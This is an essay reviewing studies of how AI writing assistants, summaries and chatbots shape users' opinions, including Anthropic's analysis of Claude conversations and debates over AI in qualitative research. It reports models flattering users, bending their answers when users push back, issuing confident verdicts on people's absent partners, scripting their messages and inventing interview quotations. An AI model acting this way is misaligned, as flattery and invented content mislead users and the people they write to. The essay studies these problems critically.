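Jakesch and colleagues made their suggestions strongly one-sided to find out what such a tool could do, but most people use assistants that nobody has told to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, a largely separate team, tested three of these: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK each considered three political statements. For each statement, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons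 and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their own opinion.

People edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who did not know where the paragraphs came from judged the writers to be more confident with AI help (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5). Most of the writers had said they would not want AI to make their views look more extreme.

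Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, meaning departures from the impression that the person's own paragraph gave. But a person's own paragraph can also misrepresent her. Someone who feels strongly but writes hesitantly may come across more accurately in the AI version, and many participants seem to have felt that this was true of them. That does not fit easily with their dislike of seeming extreme, unless they did not notice that the AI version made them seem more so.

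In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings also failed. Pop-up messages about what AI tends to do to a text changed neither how often people edited it nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not measurably help either. Having the model write several paragraphs and using software to pick the one whose position seemed closest to the writer's own cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. The chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and confident, qualities people had liked. A company that adopted this method would represent its customers' positions more faithfully, but fewer of them would prefer the result.

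A model that isn't given a position to express may instead make writing more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among people who let an LLM do much of the writing than among people who had no access to one. The heavy users chose to rely on the LLM, so they may have had weaker opinions to start with. The result is compatible with the British one, because a model that has the writer's position can argue for it, while one that has only the question can easily give both sides.

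Abdulhai and colleagues also tested asking an LLM to correct only the grammar, which seems the safest request. They gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, because their perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku removed the word "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

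Across the essays, the models changed the meaning more than the students had when they revised their own work. This finding comes from software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and those scores can also reflect differences in style. The expert's comments also covered content as well as grammar, so the models had partly conflicting instructions. The reversed sentence is still an error, and a student who thought the model had corrected only her grammar might well not look for it.

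### Summaries that change the emphasis

A person who asks for a summary thinks she is getting the same content in fewer words. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones. The models' summaries often showed more selective emphasis and omission than the human ones, particularly on science and public health, though the rate varied considerably with the topic and how developers had trained the model.

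Pastorino and Moosavi studied texts but did not measure how readers responded. The experiment with shoppers did, but the researchers had created the slant themselves. Neither study shows whether the emphasis that models add unprompted changes what people conclude.

Röttger and colleagues come closer, although they used opinion paragraphs rather than summaries. Nearly 8,000 new readers rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading a paragraph on each. The AI paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. This advantage rose to 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no clear advantage when it had barely changed this. These effects are small, but they suggest that someone who accepts a draft can pass its slant on to people who never used the tool.

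### How much people keep

People seem to keep more AI text when they get more of it at once. People who received suggestions sentence by sentence accepted about one sentence in nine in full, while those who received finished paragraphs left 77 per cent of them unedited. As with the shop manager's headings, people may keep text because they agree with it. They can also rewrite every sentence and still keep the argument.

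Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to detect influence that falls short of copying. They asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. They then compared every answer with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the person had seen it, since two texts about the same story will overlap anyway. Their simplest measure is

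*J* = (different words that appear in both texts) / (different words that appear in either).

It averaged 0.093 for people who had not seen the suggestion and 0.108 for people who had. Most of the increase came from the task in which the AI gave a full answer, and little came from the task in which it gave only an outline. Similarity in meaning also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. This measure may have missed something, because 37 of the 47 people said they had used the suggestion, and they mentioned its direction about twice as often as its wording.

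The researchers then built an editor meant to make writers reflect. The writer pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and bars beside her draft show how similar the two are as she types. Four students tried it. One worked to lower the bars, while another saw how low they were and concluded that there was room to rely on the AI more. Unlike a general warning, the bars give writers information about their own text. But a writer might lower them by rewording a borrowed argument, and a trial with four people cannot show whether the editor changes what anyone thinks.

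### The case for accepting the help

A shift of half a point on a five-point scale is modest, and the experiments measured it soon after people had finished writing. It might disappear within a week or build up over months of daily use. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. For an assistant to do that, the shift would have to last until polling day, be large enough to change votes, and not be cancelled out by campaigns, friends or rival assistants. None of the experiments tested these conditions.

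People also frame things for one another. Some of the human-written news summaries contained framing, and a colleague who redrafts a letter, or a charity that supplies a template for complaints, decides much of what the letter will be about. The main difference is scale, because millions of people get help from the same few models, while an editor with a favourite theme affects only the authors she edits. In the essays on self-driving cars, the students' own revisions went in many directions, while models from three companies all moved the essays in the same direction.

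Some writers benefit a good deal from AI help. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, imagines a researcher who has good data and reads English fluently, but needs three hours to write a page that takes a native speaker one hour. An LLM saves her most of the extra time without changing her evidence. Fourie argues that if clumsy English was hiding good work, better prose gives readers a more accurate idea of it. The British study offers some support for this, since AI help added about 18 points of apparent confidence for people whose own paragraphs seemed least confident, and less than 3 for people who already seemed confident.

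Fourie warns against asking an LLM for help too early. A historian might find a document that the familiar explanation of an event cannot account for. If she asks an LLM for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will probably get a clear version of the familiar explanation, and then spend her time improving it instead of building an account from the archive. Fourie says that nobody has tested this on scholars, though the interviews about social media describe something similar. Fourie advises writing one's own account first and getting help with the language afterwards. Naaman does this so that he knows the initial idea is his.

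The British study tested part of this advice, because everyone in it wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI's. When the model rewrote that paragraph, readers' impressions of the writer changed by about 5 points on average, compared with more than 10 when the model had only a rating of agreement to work from. Giving the model a full account of one's own view therefore preserves more of it, though not all. Writers can also check the AI version against their own, but the people in the study left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged even though they could do this.

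## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the topic and often the AI's opinion too. Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask when nobody has set them a task. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors were at other institutions. The team wanted to know how often a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own beliefs, values and actions.

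### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might instead know the facts but come under pressure during the conversation to put economic needs above the environment, when she would not weigh them that way herself. Or she might know what she thinks but ask the AI to draft a public comment because she is short of time. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it, she has acted against her values without changing her mind. The grammar edit that reversed a student's sentence about self-driving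 cars could have had this effect.

Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so the team mostly measured the potential for harm. They looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or value-laden actions. They compare these conversations to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what she understands about her health. That control creates potential for harm, but the patient is harmed only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests. The team counted actual harm only where the transcript contained signs of it, such as a user saying that she had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

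They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. These were vulnerability, such as being in a crisis; emotional attachment to the AI; dependence on it in daily life; and "authority projection", which means placing the AI's judgement above one's own.

On this account, whether deference is disempowering depends on where it leads. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else has authority, without necessarily being disempowered. The trainee who defers to a well-tested X-ray system ends up with more accurate beliefs about wrists, so she has lost nothing that the study measures. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values.

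Sharma and colleagues therefore judge beliefs by whether they are accurate, but values by whether they are the person's own. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning AI can disempower users by substituting its judgement for theirs. So if a user asks whether she was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates, the exchange counts as having mild potential for harm if Claude says yes, but not if Claude asks what matters to her. Landes and colleagues would approve, since they favour "Socratic" advisers. But someone who thinks good moral advice is sometimes blunt could read part of the value-judgement figures as a count of people who asked for blunt advice and got it.

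### Claude as the rater

The team studied the main sample with Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing usage without exposing what individuals wrote, so no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated every kind of risk and every amplifying factor in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what had happened, and Clio grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The users' remarks in these summaries are illustrations, not exact quotations, and the team noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

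To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched these labels in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate test, the screening step discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full ratings put at moderate or severe on at least one scale.

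The rater was also a Claude model, judging conversations with other Claude models. If they all apply the same mistaken standard for sensible advice, the rater may miss the mistake. The human labels offer some protection, but they come from one person. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other researchers could repeat the exercise with different models and different companies' chatbots.

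### How common the risks were

The table combines figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's own account of it.

| Share of all conversations (per cent) | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.48 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Delegated value judgements | 0.53 | 0.048 | None found |
| Delegated actions | 0.88 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

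The team looked for actual harm in moderate as well as severe cases, so the last column can exceed the one before it. For beliefs, signs of actual distortion were about a tenth as common as moderate or severe potential for distortion; for actions, they were about a fiftieth as common.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software. Software came up in roughly 40 per cent of all conversations.

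Very low rates are hard to measure with an imperfect rater. Opus 4.5 marked about 1,140 conversations, just over 1 per cent of those it rated, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly marked 1 in 100 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a different model and different conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Their model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two of the researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from LLM raters.

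The figures for actual harm may also be too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard these figures as probably a lower bound, although false alarms could still make them too high. The researchers also say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable than any single figure, since it could be wrong only if the rater raised far more false alarms about relationships than about code.

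### Verdicts on people who were not there

The conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Users described a partner's messages or moods and asked whether the partner loved them or was manipulating them. In the worst cases, Claude answered with certainty, called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told users to leave. Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed with what the user already suspected. Users then built on that agreement, so many of these conversations became more extreme as they went on.

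Claude had heard only the user's side. A friend giving advice has too, but the friend may have met the partner and may later hear his side. The rater also had only the user's account, so some of its ratings are doubtful. Some of the partners Claude called abusive presumably were, and a woman in danger may need someone to tell her so. Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis, safety should come before helping someone clarify her values.

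Users usually sought Claude's judgement actively, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and mostly accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement, and says Claude obliged instead of turning the question back to them. Users disputed its suggestions about what to do somewhat more often than its verdicts on right and wrong, which they disputed especially rarely.

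Most delegated actions followed complete scripts that Claude had written. Some users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were dating, then sent what it wrote. Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. In about 50 conversations that the system grouped together, people had sent such messages to partners, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The recipients were also affected because, like the readers in the British study of political paragraphs, they were forming an impression of someone from words a model had chosen, probably without knowing it.

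Users sometimes try to hand over responsibility along with the decision. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, talked to the AI about a relationship and then told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." The participant could blame the chatbot, but the chatbot would not bear the consequences.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests another way to study such conversations, by classifying what the user asks for. It distinguishes asking the AI to decide from asking it how to decide, and asking for a moral judgement from asking for other perspectives. Someone who asks "Should I leave him?" requests a verdict, while someone who asks what she ought to consider still decides for herself. A researcher can make this distinction without guessing at the user's values. But it doesn't show how much the AI influences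 her, because a list of things to consider also directs her attention to some parts of the relationship and away from others.

### Putting the AI above oneself

Of the four amplifying factors, authority projection sounds most like granting a source epistemic authority, but the study defined it narrowly. To count, a user had to say, in effect, that the AI's judgement ranked above their own, for example by writing "you know better than me". Under the rating instructions, someone who asks for help with 20 decisions but never calls the AI's judgement superior is showing dependence, not authority projection.

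By this definition, it was rare. Anthropic reports the severe form in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, compared with 1 in 300 for severe vulnerability. Most often, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. Others addressed it as "Master", as a parent or as a god, and asked its permission to eat or sleep. The rater also flagged users who required Claude to call *them* "Master".

These figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people treat Claude as an epistemic authority. They count someone who tells Claude in a game that she submits to its wisdom, though she may believe none of its advice, and they miss someone who quietly takes its word about her marriage over her own. The people who consulted a chatbot about reasoning puzzles accepted most of its wrong answers without addressing it as an authority. Explicit deference can also be reasonable, since a user who tells Claude that it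 knows more tax law than she does may be right.

Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with signs of actual harm. That might mean people who look up to an AI are more likely to act on its mistakes. But the same model rated these patterns and the signs of harm from the same text, and people who write openly about their feelings give it more evidence of both.

### What users approved of

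Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 560,000 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given a thumbs up to about 80 per cent overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The share was higher for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

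People unsurprisingly like being agreed with or having a difficult message written for them. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that made them think harder. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may also want to defer to Claude. But if Anthropic trained Claude simply to earn more approval, the training could encourage such conversations.

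Users gave below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's output and regretted it. This is nearly true by definition, because under the instructions for identifying harm, an action counted only if the user had expressed regret or something like it. It is more informative that users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they had not noticed the mistake. A company that relies on complaints to find such cases will miss many of them.

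The team then tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. So using the preference model did not favour such replies as strongly as using raw approval might have, but it did little to discourage them.

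Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common among the rated conversations, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had less reason to rate other conversations as Claude made fewer basic errors, which would leave personal ones as a larger share. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

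### What single transcripts miss

The rater found no cases of actual harm from delegated value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The rater counted a case only if the user said, in the same conversation, that she had adopted a value because of Claude and no longer endorsed it. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would never say this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes how easily such a shift can happen. In this experiment, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later, although participants remained unaware that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. Nobody had told Claude to persuade its users, so the experiment doesn't show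 how often their values changed, but it does show that a search for expressions of regret could miss such changes completely.

Rates per conversation also do not translate into rates per person. Suppose someone has 500 conversations with Claude in a year, and each has the average 0.076 per cent chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs. The chance that at least one of them has it is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32,

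or about one in three. But the risk is surely not spread so evenly. If it falls mostly on a few people who return to the same worry every night, most users will never have such a conversation, while those few will have dozens. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

Moore and colleagues had users' whole chat histories, though from a very different group. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. About half of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of their messages. That category includes merely summarising what the user had said, but in 37.5 per cent of their messages the chatbots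 attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas.

Because the researchers selected people who had come to harm, these figures cannot show how common such harm is or how chatbots talk to people who stay well. They do support one pattern in the Anthropic data, in which a user proposes something, the AI praises it, and the user goes further. They also show that this pattern occurs with other chatbots and can continue across hundreds of conversations, each of which would look less alarming alone.

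### What Anthropic changed

In April 2026, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* followed up with a sample of a million conversations. About 6 per cent of users in the sample were asking what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It was also sycophantic more often when the user argued with it (18 per cent) than when the user did not (9 per cent).

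This complicates an assumption in the December study, whose rating instructions generally treat pushing back as a sign that a user is keeping her own judgement. A user who pushes until Claude agrees is worse off than if she had asked nobody, because she leaves with the opinion she brought and the false impression that an independent adviser shares it.

Anthropic used the ways people had pushed back to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The company then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In this test, again graded by a Claude model, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says it can't tell how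 much of the improvement came from this training, since much else changes between models.

In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answer is better, but it is still a verdict, and a franker Claude's more accurate verdicts may give people more reason to defer. In its account of the December study, Anthropic had already said that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often take part in undermining their own autonomy. It proposed safeguards that track patterns over time instead of single replies, and suggested teaching people to notice when they are handing over a judgement.

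Handing the question back is not always the better response, however. In the April sample, 22 per cent of people mentioned that they had sought help from friends, family, professionals or other digital sources. Some told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Claude can reasonably ask a person with credit card debt and no adviser what matters most to her, but she also needs to know which debt to pay first.

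## Researchers who let a model interpret interviews

The people in Anthropic's sample asked Claude to interpret their own lives, whereas qualitative researchers interpret other people's lives, usually by interviewing them and working out what their answers mean. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own marriage can compare its answer with what she knows, but readers of an interview study have usually never met the participants and see only the few quotations the researcher picked.

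### From a recording to a finding

Most of the dispute about AI in this work concerns thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning across interviews or other texts. Suppose a researcher has interviewed 20 people who look after an elderly parent at home. One of them says:

"My sister rings on Sundays and tells me I'm a saint. [Laughs.] I'd half painted the kitchen when Mum moved in. It's still half painted."

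The researcher transcribes the recording, then codes the transcript by attaching short labels to passages. She groups the codes from all 20 interviews into themes. Finally, she interprets the themes by explaining how they answer her research question. In practice, she goes back and forth between these stages.

| Stage | What the researcher might write | What a model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The words and the laugh | The words, perhaps without the laugh |
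| Coding | "Praise instead of help"; "life on hold" | "Emotional support from sibling"; "delayed home improvements" |
| Themes | "Families praise the person they leave to do the work" | "Family relationships"; "effects on daily life" |
| Interpretation | Being called a saint makes it harder to ask for help | A fluent paragraph arguing this, or the opposite |

The model's codes here are plain, though a current model might well suggest "praise instead of help" if she asked it to look for less obvious meanings. But if the transcript omits the laugh, the sister's praise looks like simple kindness, and anyone working from the text lacks the best evidence that it wasn't. Transcription is mostly organisational work, but someone still has to decide what counts as part of the answer.

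### Two ideas of a good analysis

Some teams want their coders to agree. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) describes how six researchers sought agreement when coding interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, a condition that causes incontinence. The researchers coded the same transcript separately, then met to settle their differences. After three rounds they had a shared list of codes, and a second person checked the coding of every transcript. If people working separately attach the same code to a passage, the code probably does not depend much on who was reading.

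Reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, has a different aim. Glessmer (2026) quotes their view that the researcher's subjectivity is "a resource for research" and that coding can never be accurate, because it is interpretation. A researcher who once nursed her father might hear resentment in the passage about the kitchen, while another, who is the sister who rings on Sundays in her own family, might hear an accusation. Each has to examine how her history affects what she notices and tell her readers, but neither needs a second coder to correct her.

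*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) uses older names for a similar contrast. "Small q" research applies qualitative techniques as procedures, often within medical or mixed-method studies. In "Big Q" research, the method has to fit the researcher's values and view of what knowledge is.

### The open letter

In Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries take a position against AI in the second kind of work. The journal *Qualitative Inquiry* put the letter online in December 2025. It gives three grounds:

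- Generative AI cannot make meaning, because it predicts text statistically without understanding the world or the language.
- Qualitative research is a human practice and should remain one.
- AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it.

According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (2026), the letter describes the third ground as more ethical than methodological, but connected with the other two. The letter concludes that AI is inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

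I think the second ground best explains why AI is banned even from initial coding, which sounds like the kind of chore that product managers at Microsoft were happy to delegate. In reflexive analysis, the researcher codes partly in order to notice things. While labelling her 20 transcripts line by line, she might realise that half her interviewees laugh when they mention a brother or sister. If a model does the labelling, she gets the labels but may never notice the laughter. It is therefore hard to separate organisational labour from judgement in this method, even if the distinction works well enough for meeting notes.

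The letter's title and abstract limit the rejection to reflexive approaches, but De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, points out that the letter also says qualitative research in general should remain "distinctly human". Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reject AI for qualitative coding more broadly, on the grounds that the systems are commercially opaque, poorly documented and prone to incorrect output. Better systems and careful checking could reduce these problems, but they would not answer the objection that researchers should do the work themselves.

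### The replies

Several replies accept part of the letter. In *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026), Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues want researchers to engage critically with AI, and warn that rejecting it entirely could cut qualitative research off from other fields. According to *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026), Friese and Nguyen-Trung have also criticised studies of AI-driven analysis written by computer scientists and other technical authors. Another reply, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also opposes a categorical ban.

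Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning-making, bias and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh wants the debate to focus on epistemic authority and to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person. In the study of carers, a researcher would lead the analysis if she coded the interviews herself and then asked a model what she had missed. If she instead accepted a model's themes and searched the transcripts for quotations to support them, the model would determine what the interviews were about.

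This seems a better question than whether a machine can make meaning. Reflexive researchers already get ideas from novels, theories and chance remarks, and a novel does not understand their interviews either. If a researcher rereads a passage because of the label "delayed home improvements" and decides that the kitchen stands for the life her interviewee had planned, the interpretation is hers. Landes and colleagues would call this inspiration rather than deference. A supporter of the letter can answer that researchers will not keep using AI this way once it offers them finished themes. That is a reasonable worry, but it is a prediction about researchers' behaviour, not a claim about whether a machine can make meaning.

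The strongest practical case for AI is that it lets researchers read material that nobody would otherwise read. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions, which two research assistants would have needed an estimated most of an academic year to analyse. AI agreed with expert analysts about the children's reasoning 96 per cent of the time. In one disagreement, it counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed the anecdote, but decided on reflection that they had been wrong. Goh concludes that AI can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive itself.

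Goh has a financial interest in the conclusion, as the head of a company that sells AI for qualitative analysis, but the anecdote is a good example of how a second reading can help. Many researchers work alone and have no colleague to disagree with them. Goh adds that a ban would most harm underfunded teams and those in the Global South, and would leave many people's experiences unstudied. This argument is strongest where the alternative is no analysis at all, and weaker where a small team would use AI to avoid reading the interviews, since such a team also has the fewest people to check the output.

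### A bad result with Copilot, and a better one

Three months before the letter appeared, its lead author published a test of AI analysis. In September 2024, Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot five published health datasets, with a single prompt that asked for every stage of thematic analysis in 800 words. On average, 57.5 per cent of the quotations it supplied for a dataset were not in the data. It also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long.

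The researchers also checked the published human analyses and classed an average of 14.8 per cent of the quotations in them as fabricated. That figure may be too high, because only 15 of the 54 interviews for one study were public, and a genuine quotation from the other 39 could have been classed as fabricated.

De Paoli repeated the test on one of the datasets, interviews with parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who work with them. In the earlier test, Copilot had produced eight quotations, seven of them fabricated, and no themes about the practitioners. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time, had it merge duplicate codes, and only then asked for themes. This produced themes for both groups. De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the interviews, though four had words missing.

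So the invented quotations resulted largely from how the first team had used an early tool. The repeat is weaker evidence about the quality of the themes, because De Paoli matched them to the published ones mainly by comparing labels. De Paoli thinks the results were good enough to keep testing, but does not think the system did better than the original researchers. The letter's objection would still apply to De Paoli's procedure even if every quotation were perfect.

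### What the models missed and added

Pechilis and colleagues analysed their Ugandan interviews a second time with a university tool based on GPT-4o. When the tool created its own codes, it produced 39, compared with the team's 54, and 35 of them expressed equivalent ideas. The themes differed more. Where the human team had "self-hatred", the tool had "emotional impact", which could have been guessed from the research question. Half of the tool's quotations about living with fistula were paraphrases in quotation marks.

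In one genuine quotation, a woman recalled people telling her that she would never heal and was meant to die, but the tool left out her next sentence, in which she said she had asked herself why she did not kill herself. The tool also dropped words the women had used to describe their daily work, such as "digging" and "jerrycan", and kept only the general idea of physical activity. These omissions complicate Goh's argument about the Global South, because a study can include more people and still lose what they said.

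With the tool, a researcher spent about 2.5 hours on work that had taken the team 15. But the team spent another 59 hours applying codes to the transcripts, which the tool did not do. So the tool replaced the work that required the most judgement, but not the most repetitive work. Pechilis and colleagues suggest that drawing up the list of codes may be a reliable use of AI, since the two lists were so similar. That would save about nine hours, many of them spent in meetings where researchers from Uganda and the United States compared their readings of the same interview. The team treated its own analysis as the gold standard, so the comparison could hardly have favoured the tool.

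*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) reports a more neutral test, based on a two-hour discussion among seven patients about an AI tool for recommending exercise. A panel of three researchers decided which of ten codes applied to each of 124 passages, for a total of 1,240 yes-or-no decisions. Two other researchers and three AI systems, based on ChatGPT and Claude, then made the same decisions without seeing the panel's. The two researchers agreed with the panel on 92.7 per cent of decisions and the AI systems on 93.5 per cent.

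These figures sound impressive until one asks how often a code applied at all. The panel said yes to only 7.8 per cent of decisions, so a coder who left every box blank would have agreed with it 92.2 per cent of the time. One of the two people did slightly worse than that. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

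where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the blank sheet scores 0. In this study, chance agreement was about 89 per cent for the human coders, so their kappa was

(0.927 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.34.

The AI systems had an average kappa of 0.34, the same as the human coders. Of the codes the panel had applied, the human coders found 34 per cent and the AI systems 30 per cent. The systems were about as good as the human coders at reproducing the panel's reading, though neither group did it well. Kappa tends to be low when codes are rare, however. There were also only two human coders, both from the same university, and a different pair might have set a higher standard.

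When the coders devised their own codes, the people tended to describe impersonal care as a problem between patients and staff, while the AI systems tended to describe it as a fault in the design of services. The AI systems were worse at identifying peer support that participants implied but didn't state. However, when a patient asked whether the tool could adapt to a fluctuating condition, the AI systems more readily interpreted the question as a requirement for flexible programmes, which only one of the two people had coded separately. They also interpreted some passages as being about AI when the passages had little to do with it. Only 2 of their 168 supporting quotations failed to match the transcript or support the code, but in 14 cases they had coded the researchers' own remarks, despite instructions not to.

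A third comparison used newer models and a looser measure. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Bai and Finkelstein (2026) gave 48 interviews with patients about home rehabilitation systems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Software converted each theme's description into a list of numbers and scored how similar the AI's themes were to those of the original researchers, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.89.

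The original researchers had found seven themes for patients with one lung disease. Gemini produced three themes under one procedure and scored 0.866, while Opus produced 27 under another and scored 0.868. Three themes would give a reader a very different account of these patients than 27 would, yet the scores are almost the same. The measure shows that the models wrote about the same subjects as the researchers, but it doesn't show that they reached the same findings.

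### What agreement can settle

Hill and colleagues say that their panel's reading was a consensus rather than the truth. This is not a major obstacle for a team that codes for agreement. Such a team wants to know whether a model could replace one of its coders. It can compare the model's kappa with a human coder's and check which codes the model applies poorly.

A reflexive researcher can't use kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, to decide whether to use the model. If the model agreed with her perfectly, that might mean only that her codes were so obvious that her standpoint had added nothing. If it disagreed, she wouldn't conclude that either of them was wrong, because she would expect a colleague to disagree too. One reader commented under Goh's article that anyone who judges thematic analysis by agreement between coders has misunderstood the reflexive kind.

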